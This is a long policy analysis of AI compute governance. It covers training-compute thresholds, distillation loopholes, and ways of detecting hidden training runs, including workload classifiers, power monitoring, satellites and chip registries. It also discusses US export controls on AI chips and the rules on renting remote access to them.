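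These limits narrow Ord's example, but they don't fix the problem with the threshold. On most tasks, the 10^24 FLOP model would stop improving at the equivalent of about 10^26 FLOP, which is still ten times the EU's threshold.

The plateaus have also moved. Ord noted that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observed that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and that nearly every other leading company had copied the approach. OpenAI's models also improved for years with little change in pre-training loss, which makes an early, general plateau look unlikely. But this improvement doesn't show how much of the gain came from inference, because developers had also greatly increased reinforcement learning,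 which the EU and California do count. Progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, also doesn't show where gains level off in laboratory biology.

A developer can also make gains from extra inference permanent by training a model on the results. DeepMind's Go system, AlphaGo Zero, used a long search to improve on its first guesses about each move, trained its network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. Ord suggested that language models might improve in the same way, though it was unclear whether the process would work or would soon stall. If it did work, users would get the benefit of the extra inference without the model having to repeat it each time.

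### What regulators could do at inference

Most of this capability is gained after training ends, so a regulator might look for controls on running models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty such controls and rates how ready they are, based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Purpose | In commercial use | Further off |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counts of tokens per request, separate counts of reasoning tokens, records of the region that served a request, customer identification | Logs of which parts of a model were active (two to three years), energy use per request (speculative) |
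| Verification | Authenticated records of an AI agent's actions, evaluation reports, logs of sources, readable reasoning | Proof that a model ran in secure hardware (two to three years), mathematical proofs and hardware certificates for each output (five to ten years) |
| Enforcement | Access controls, output filters, regional limits, rate limits, permissions for agents, isolated environments for tools, shutdown | None |

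Fifteen of the twenty measures are in the middle column, but this is less encouraging than it looks because Ansari rated a measure as deployable if a major provider already had the basic technology in production, whether or not it would satisfy a regulator. For instance, a company that counts tokens for billing has no duty to notice that a customer is spending 10,000 times the usual amount on one problem. Ansari also found no measure adequate against a highly technically capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove built-in safeguards. The ratings also involve some judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

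Ansari compared three threshold regimes (the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and a British code without statutory force) and found that none attached an obligation to inference. The finding rests on only one binding law, the AI Act. California's SB 53 would not have changed the result, since its compute count covers only training.

### Counting the teacher

The most direct way to close the distillation loophole is to count the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that a student model should fall under the rules whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold. Alternatively, regulators could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including failed attempts and payments to outside providers. Developers would estimate the compute used for a closed teacher model and justify the estimate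 in an itemised report. A separate cost threshold would serve as a backstop, because a company knows what it paid a supplier even if it doesn't know how many FLOP the supplier used.

Casper and colleagues would exempt open models that a developer gets for free, partly because their records are often poor. To prevent abuse, a developer would still have to count an open model that it had recently released itself. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and proposes tracing every computation that could have changed a model's output, back through earlier models, until the trail reaches a significant human contribution. This would close more loopholes, but the calculation would probably be impossible to complete for a model trained on web pages that other models helped to write.

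Counting all of a teacher model's training compute toward its student can also overstate what the student learned. The Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples would add all of o1's training compute to the student's total, although they transferred only some of o1's skills. New York's original RAISE Act addressed this sensibly by covering models distilled from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). The legislature later removed the distillation clause (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

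Concealment is a more serious obstacle, because the rule depends on developers to declare their teacher models, and those who break a provider's terms to obtain the outputs have a strong reason not to. If the US agencies are right about the six companies, an accounting standard would have caught none of them unless American providers shared their records of suspicious use. Counting the teacher is still worthwhile because it stops a law-abiding company from using a private teacher to avoid the rules.

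### A lower threshold for reasoning models

To account for inference compute, Ord considered keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models and setting a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into the equivalent training compute and add it to the model's total. Under their method, a model could cross the threshold because of how someone ran it, possibly without its developer's knowledge. Ord's approach avoids this problem because officials can apply it before anyone uses the model.

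Ord's own objection was that two thresholds would make the rule more complex and its boundaries less clear. A stronger objection now is that practically every leading developer trains models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly all the models that matter and the higher one would hardly matter. Regulators would in effect have cut the general threshold a hundredfold, and would receive extra notifications about unremarkable models. Even that cut might be too small for coding, and so for cyberattacks, where more inference can make up for a reduction in training compute of up to 10,000-fold. A 10^26 threshold would have to fall to 10^22 to allow for this, and hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 by the end of 2024.

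### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to pick out dangerous models. Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. The company would have to account for all its risky activities, including its small reasoning models, its use of many models together, and its protection of algorithmic secrets. It might also report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found. Nobody would need to decide whether a fine-tuned or distilled system counted as a new model, or which parts of its history belonged in the FLOP total.

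A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this was manageable, because banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and few developers are large enough to need watching.

They found it harder to answer the objection that danger may spread to developers well behind the frontier. Distillation makes this more likely, since it lets a company with a modest budget acquire some of the abilities that a richer one spent billions to develop. A spending rule that covers the richer company may miss the imitator, and a national law may be unenforceable against an imitator abroad.

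The company rules that states have passed so far are weaker still, because they keep the compute threshold. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's law works similarly. A company that reached a dangerous capability through distillation, with 10^24 operations of its own training, would escape both laws whatever its revenue.

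A pure spending test would at least remove that gap for large companies, and it seems the best of the three repairs for the developers most likely to reach a dangerous new capability first. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted that they had no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They were more confident about investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, which would help regardless of who built the model used in an attack.

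## Finding large training runs and hidden data centres

Rules based on spending, like rules based on compute, depend heavily on what companies report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, pointed out that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them or to discover undeclared training runs. A developer who intends to break a rule won't report the run, so officials need another way to find it.

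| Method | What it observes | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer rented, and for how long | Chips the developer owns, or rents elsewhere |
| Customer identification | Who is renting the chips | Owners hidden behind a false identity |
| Workload classification | Physical signs that a chip is training a model | What the model is learning |
| Power monitoring | Large or unusually steady use of electricity | What the electricity is for, and any off-grid supply |
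| Satellite imagery | Construction, cooling equipment and heat | Small facilities, and what the chips compute |
| Inspections | The chips, logs and wiring at one site | Sites that aren't on the inspectors' list |
| Whistleblowers | Plans and purposes | Projects whose staff keep quiet |

### What cloud companies know about their customers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already keep detailed records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assesses how easily a customer could falsify each kind of data that large and small providers collect. Billing records were the hardest to falsify, because the provider supplies the chips and knows how many the customer rented, of what type and for how long.

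Those three facts set an upper limit on the compute a customer can have used. The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that researchers often use as a unit for measuring AI hardware, can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed, the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 10 million chip-hours to train. At 40 percent of that speed, which is more realistic, it would take about 25 million. A provider that has billed a customer for only one million H100-hours can therefore rule out that the customer trained such a model there. It can't tell what the customer did elsewhere, or even whether the rented chips were training anything.

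Customer identification is weaker. Providers collect names, card details and internet addresses, but customers can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues suggested borrowing the stricter checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on who ultimately owns a company. Such checks are expensive, but providers would need them only for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. In a related proposal described by Ansari, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggest that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at any code or data. The main obstacle is that a customer turned away by one company can try another, possibly in a different country, so the totals are of little use unless providers share them.

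### Telling training from other work

A provider can also try to infer what its chips are doing, which is called workload classification. Training and inference differ in their power use, memory traffic and communication between machines, and a program can learn to tell them apart. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody was trying to fool those classifiers, and Ansari, writing in April 2026, found no systematic tests against users who disguised their work.

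Two studies have since begun to fill that gap. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to detect them, which produced 20 families of disguise.

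On the whole collection, the classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. A harder test left one family of disguises out of the training data and checked whether the classifier still recognised it. The classifier averaged 95.2 percent on disguises that someone could devise without inside knowledge. When the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Runs that used several chips at once were much easier to catch, at 99.6 percent or better. This is encouraging because large training runs use thousands of chips, but the largest machines in the study had only eight.

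Training is hard to disguise partly because it needs about three times as much computation per token as inference does. A developer can spread the extra work out or hide it among other tasks, but can't train the model without doing it.

False alarms may cause more trouble than missed runs. The classifier misclassified about 3 percent of non-training work as training. If that rate held for whole jobs, a provider with 100,000 non-training jobs would have about 3,000 false alarms to investigate. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator can adjust the cut-off, but reducing false alarms would mean missing more training.

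Their method also assumes that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a tenant, because the company controls the machine. But a developer that owns its chips could forge the readings unless the hardware prevented it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to avoid this problem by clamping a current sensor around a chip's power cable. Using five seconds of measurements, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

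Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises. These slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent, so an evader would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time for the same amount of training. Even when the classifier had not been trained on a disguise, it caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how well the system would catch a new one. They also tested only one chip. To use such sensors on thousands of chips, a regulator would need access to the building and probably a continuous presence there.

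These results make the 95 percent figure out of date. Classifiers have become more accurate on ordinary work, but there is now evidence that a determined user can sometimes evade them by accepting some drawbacks.

### Runs split between accounts

A developer might instead split a large run into pieces, each below the reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Reuel and colleagues listed it among the unsolved problems in classifying workloads. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect it.

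Their design makes five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run training at the frontier.
- Those companies can record each job's compute, communication and duration without reading the customer's code.
- They can establish who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish a new model within about 18 months.

The system first screens individual jobs. It labels a job as training if the customer says so, or if the job's total compute, speed and bandwidth between machines all exceed set thresholds. If only some of them do, it labels the job as potential training. The compute threshold for a single job is perhaps 10^24 operations where the law sets 10^26, low enough to catch jobs that are parts of a larger training run.

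For each customer, it then adds up the jobs that ran one after another, the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and combinations of the two. If a developer split a run into 50 jobs of 2 × 10^24 operations, each job would fall below the law's threshold, but the screening would pick up all 50 and total them at 10^26 operations. An inspector would then take a closer look.

There is also a speed limit, so that a developer can't escape by training very slowly. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For 10^26 operations over three years, the limit is about 10^18 operations per second. They consider such a delay effectively safe because the rest of the field would have moved on and governments would have had time to react. This reasoning works well for a company racing for the lead, but it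 is less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the model would be just as capable of that three years later.

Seferis and Fist supported the design by reasoning through possible evasions, and did not test it on real or simulated cloud records. They argued, for example, that fake activity can add to a job's compute and communication but can never reduce them. They did not estimate how many innocent customers the system would flag, and there could be many, since one high reading is enough for a label of potential training. The design also sorts jobs by customer, so its reliable billing data is only as useful as the much less reliable identity data attached to it. The whole design depends on providers reporting to a central body, and this reporting existed only in part when Seferis and Fist wrote.

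They named three trends that could undermine the method. Falling compute requirements would force regulators to keep lowering the limits, though the procedure would still work. Open-weight models are harder to handle because removing their safeguards takes very little compute, so there is no large run to detect. The only outright failure they found would come from training methods that let separate sites work with almost no communication, since the system would then have no basis for adding their compute together. They thought this unlikely at the frontier because such experiments had been about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs.

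### Three tasks and a breaking point

None of this helps with chips that a developer owns and keeps in a secret location. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied that problem for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. They divided enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. For each task, they looked for the enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold (or equivalent facility size) at which a policy stops being effective.

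Inspectors in a monitored facility can check each chip individually and, as a last resort, cut the power. A lower threshold gives them more facilities to watch, but the method still works. New chips come from so few factories that governments could in principle track them all, whatever the threshold. But a lower threshold makes hidden facilities harder to find, because smaller buildings show fainter signs and resemble more ordinary buildings.

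Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size is recognisable by its large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Its computers might fit into 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. A facility a tenth of that size can use air-cooled equipment like that found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

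The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public project that used a program to search satellite images for data centres. The program found every known facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses don't establish a lower limit on the size of facility that can be detected, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

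Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures on existing chips from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch had used permits, company documents and satellite images to map facilities holding about 3 million, or 15 percent, of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. It had concentrated on the largest sites, so a full search would find more. Epoch could trace 15.7 million chips to the company that owned them, but ownership does not reveal where the chips are. The other 4.5 million included about 1.1 million attributed to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

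Even the smallest facility that satellites can reliably find, with about 10,000 H100s, could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month if its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then three years later about 370 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and satellites would probably miss them. Finding hidden capacity therefore fails first. The strictest proposal Koopmanschap and Barten examined, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, about 1/625 of the size satellites can reliably find.

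The comparison between the three tasks is weaker than the argument about size. Koopmanschap and Barten assumed that a full programme of chip tracking and monitored facilities would work, and did not examine how the US and China, for instance, would check each other's enforcement. Detecting hidden capacity may fail first in their comparison partly because they examined it most sceptically.

### Deliberate concealment

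These estimates apply to owners who aren't hiding anything. If owners actively conceal their facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they thought the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly finds that a seabed site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. It would be easier to detect during construction than afterwards, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and governments can track the ships that lay power cables. Underground sites would be easier to maintain than underwater ones, and a developer could disguise their construction as mining, but the finished sites might be easier to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments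 already have ways to detect underground construction.

Satellite images are most useful for deciding where to look more closely. Visual images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Infrared images can also show steady heat, which suggests that the machines are running. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite imagery this way, to check what governments have told it and to plan inspections (Wasil et al., 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

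### Following the electricity

Electricity use might reveal data centres that look ordinary from above, but Koopmanschap and Barten doubted that it would help much with small ones. Even a steady demand of 10 megawatts could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, and a data centre using 100 kilowatts is hard to distinguish from millions of American businesses. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts.

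*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) is much more optimistic. Parshall considered sites as small as the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A site that size would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households, so it could not be mistaken for an ordinary home. Many businesses use that much power, but most close at night, so their average demand is about half their peak. A training site runs around the clock, which keeps its average close to its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. Parshall concluded that inspectors could almost always identify a site with its own meter.

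Utilities have found loads of this size before. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity it sent down each line with the amount its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This method would not detect a developer that pays its bills, because no electricity would be missing. In a closer precedent, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average use exceeded 3.8 kilowatts. Such lists also intrude on customers' privacy, since high consumption is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

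A site that shares the meter of a large factory or office is harder to find, and Parshall does not claim to detect it directly. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. If k of N possible hosts conceal a site and inspectors always recognise one when they visit, the number of visits needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is about

n ≈ 3N/k.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, since the inspectors accept a 1-in-20 chance of missing every hidden site. With 235,000 possible hosts and 100 hidden sites, they would need about 7,000 visits, or 3,500 a year for two years. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 a year.

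A smaller run is harder to catch because it needs fewer sites. In Parshall's less favourable scenarios, where small sites could hide inside much larger hosts, a 95 percent chance of detecting a run within two years required about 800 inspections a year at 10^27 FLOP, 6,700 at 10^26 and 40,000 at 10^25. Parshall agrees with Koopmanschap and Barten that the search gets harder as the compute needed for a capability falls, but puts the point at which it fails far lower, at about 25 kilowatts instead of 10 megawatts.

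Much of the disagreement is about who is searching. Parshall assumes that inspectors have trustworthy data from their own country's grid, and leaves out off-grid power. A government looking for a company within its borders might meet those conditions, but a foreign government looking for a secret state programme would not, because the suspected state would supply the data.

It also matters how badly the developer wants the model. Parshall applies a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational developer evades only if

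P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty).

A 95 percent chance of detection deters a developer unless it values success at more than 19 times the penalty. A company that expects a frontier model to earn billions might well value success that highly if the fine is modest.

### Training spread over many sites

All these searches are easier if training has to happen in one place. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warned that this requirement was weakening. They distinguished distributed training, in which a developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which uses computers contributed by a community. Both could make training harder to detect and shut down. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that a well-funded developer could probably exceed existing compute thresholds by training across sites too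 small for any current or proposed registration rule to cover.

This conclusion relies on extrapolation. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments, extending results from smaller models by a factor of up to 300. The largest comparable run so far used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman considered the general finding robust but the exact numbers very uncertain, especially above 10^26 FLOP. Some assumptions also make evasion easier, such as an ample supply of fresh training data. Distributed training was also much more expensive than using one large data centre, so a developer would have little reason to choose it except to avoid a rule.

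Seferis and Fist's system would not catch this kind of evasion, because it monitors rented chips and the developer Rahman describes owns its hardware. Rahman rated several other countermeasures and recommended four.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
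| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, and nobody has tested the measures against a real evader. The memory limit is the least familiar measure. Earlier proposals defined a reportable cluster by its processing speed, but memory determines how large a model each site can hold. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s in either processing speed or memory. In the simulator, this raised the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half, and an evader needed roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The higher cost might not stop a rich developer, but investigators would have more sites to find.

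### Insiders and inspectors

Extra sites also need extra people to buy, install and repair the chips. Parshall estimates that even the smallest sites would each need about one visit a year from a hardware technician. Any of these people could report what they know, which may include the project's purpose, something satellite images don't show. Rahman models a reporting programme on the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects informants from retaliation and pays them 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to create similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend these rewards to reports of unauthorised training. Such offers are much less likely to reach the staff of a secret government project abroad, so the table rates them low against states.

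Inspectors can confirm what an informant or a satellite image suggests. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify international agreements says they could count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. They could also require a data centre to log its work, then re-run a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. Most of the physical checks could begin with current technology, but inspectors need a government's permission to enter. MIRI also warns that closely monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to move to small ones.

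International inspections have usually been rare. Rahman cites the arrangement that let the US and Russia inspect each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. At that rate, inspectors would make 36 visits in two years. If they chose at random from 235,000 possible hosts, they would have about a 1.5 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 hidden sites. If satellite images, electricity records and tips cut the list to 2,350 without losing any hidden sites, the same number of visits would give them a 79 percent chance.

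*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that every verification tool is imperfect, which is a practical reason to combine them. Satellites and intelligence can show roughly what another country is doing, such as its investment in chips and power stations, but can't reliably show what the chips compute. To check that, the paper proposes that governments cooperate to install verification equipment in data centres. It assumes that distributed training loses little efficiency and that algorithms improve quickly, and still concludes that countries could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort.

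Combining methods helps less when one actor can defeat several at once. If three independent methods each had a 50 percent chance of finding a site, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance. But a state that controls the electricity company, closes its airspace and threatens informants can weaken all three.

### How far the search should reach

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech who studies internet governance, objects to the whole approach. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, Mueller argues that what people call AI is a general function of a worldwide system of distributed computing, and has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) describes that system as devices, networks, data and software, and rejects "AI" as a useful name for the thing to be governed. In a later version of the argument, Mueller concludes that there is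 no clear line between governing AI and governing the rest of the system, so proposals to govern AI tend to be infeasible or to concentrate an extraordinary amount of power in whoever enforces them.

Harack and colleagues answer the charge of infeasibility, at least for data centres whose owners or governments cooperate. Their answer on the concentration of power is weaker, because they would design the equipment to protect secrets and privacy, but somebody would still have authority over a large share of the world's computing.

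Mueller's objection is stronger the smaller the facilities a government is looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Most people would never notice a regime that covered only those, and specialised AI chips are a workable way to distinguish what it covers from ordinary computing. With a threshold of 100 kilowatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, hidden among millions of ordinary businesses with similar electricity use. If consumer chips also became good enough for dangerous training, that distinction would largely disappear and Mueller would be close to right. MIRI's 16-chip limit is below even the 100-kilowatt level, so enforcing it would mean searching the electricity records of a great many people who have nothing to do with AI.

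## Export controls and chip registries

Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips. If they keep chips from people who would hide them, inspectors have fewer hidden chips to find. The US has applied such controls to AI chips since 7 October 2022, the date that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives for the original rule. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, has revised the controls several times since, mostly with China in mind.

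Export controls rest on three assumptions: that chips stay where companies sell them, that only someone who possesses a chip can use it, and that a customer who is refused a chip can't buy an equally good one elsewhere.

### Limits, licences and end uses

A chip's performance determines whether an exporter needs a licence. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

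TPP = speed × bit length

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by the bit length stops a seller from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

Officials then decide whether to grant the licence. For most advanced chips bound for China they start from a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this in January for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, which officials now consider case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

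- Sales to China must not delay American orders.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the US.
- An independent American laboratory must check the performance of chips from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The cap on shipments matters because limiting the speed of each chip does little to limit total computing power. A customer who can't buy one fast chip may be able to buy several slower ones.

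Under end-use rules, whether a chip needs an export licence depends on what the buyer plans to do with it. A chip that could go to one customer without a licence may need one if the exporter knows that it is for a military project or, since November, for certain data centres. These rules are harder to enforce than limits on chip performance, which a laboratory can measure, because no laboratory test can show what a customer intends.

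### Chips that move after the sale

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate of diversion. It reports that data from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Parshall's figures for a small site with cooling imply 1.6 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 900,000 H100s. The real number of chips may be lower because newer chips draw more power, though they also do more work. A cluster of only 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

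This is one firm's estimate, but prices also point to an active illegal market. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. The high price suggests that the controls make chips scarce but that smugglers can still get them.

Some restricted chips may have reached Chinese companies without smuggling. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, including subsidiaries in other countries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which such subsidiaries could have bought chips without a licence, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed. The January rule partly supports the officials, since it already listed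 a presumption of denial for these sales. Even if they are right, the rule was too unclear if exporters could misread it for 18 months.

The enforcement case that drew the most attention in November 2026 involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access to chips. The difference matters because passing on the chips could have broken the export rules, whereas renting out remote access to them was generally legal until November.

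### Following each chip from factory to scrap

Export controls check a chip most carefully when it first leaves the seller, while a chip registry would continue the checks for the rest of the chip's life.

| Stage | Who reports | What the registry records |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The factory and the company that packages the chip | A permanent serial number for every working chip |
| First sale | The seller | The buyer and delivery address |
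| Installation | The data-centre operator | The site where the chip is running |
| Resale or relocation | The old and new owners | The new owner and site |
| Inspection | Inspectors | Whether a random sample of the listed chips is really there |
| Disposal | The recycler | Proof that the chip was destroyed |

The registry can then do simple bookkeeping:

missing chips = chips made − chips installed − chips in storage or transit − chips destroyed

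Suppose a data centre registers 10,000 chips and secretly sells 100 of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The operator then has to explain what happened to it. Without a registry, officials might never learn that the chips were gone. The disposal record closes the loophole of reporting a chip as broken and then selling it.

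In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) found no technological hurdles to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors or to inspecting data centres periodically. But they gave a low readiness rating to chips that verify their own location.

Chips already sold are a much harder problem. Old sales records are of limited help, since Epoch AI couldn't even identify the owners of 4.5 million existing chips. A government could offer an amnesty to owners who register, or make registration a condition of buying more chips. Neither would have much effect on someone who smuggled chips into China and doesn't expect to buy legally again.

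Barnett and colleagues cited a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If a registry covered all new chips during such a period, the unregistered older chips would fall to about a tenth of total compute. They would still be just as fast, though, and if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, they could train models that would have needed nine times as much compute two years earlier. At that growth rate, starting the registry two years later would leave ten times as much compute unregistered. Barnett and colleagues reasonably concluded that international tracking should begin soon.

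### Renting instead of buying

A perfect registry could confirm that a chip was still in Malaysia without revealing that a Chinese company was using it from Beijing. For years, US law allowed a company that couldn't legally import a chip to rent the same chip abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

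Chinese developers made heavy use of this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes giant Malaysian data centres as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. According to Downing, Nvidia had recently set its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers, which still left up to 49 percent for Chinese ones.

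A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and it covers chips already in a data centre if the operator later starts using them for such customers.

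"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that are linked. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40 percent of top speed, these chips would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a company from training a leading model in one rented data centre without a licence, but it leaves ample compute for smaller projects. The same chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks and, in theory, complete a single pass through the Shanghai team's distillation examples in about 30 seconds.

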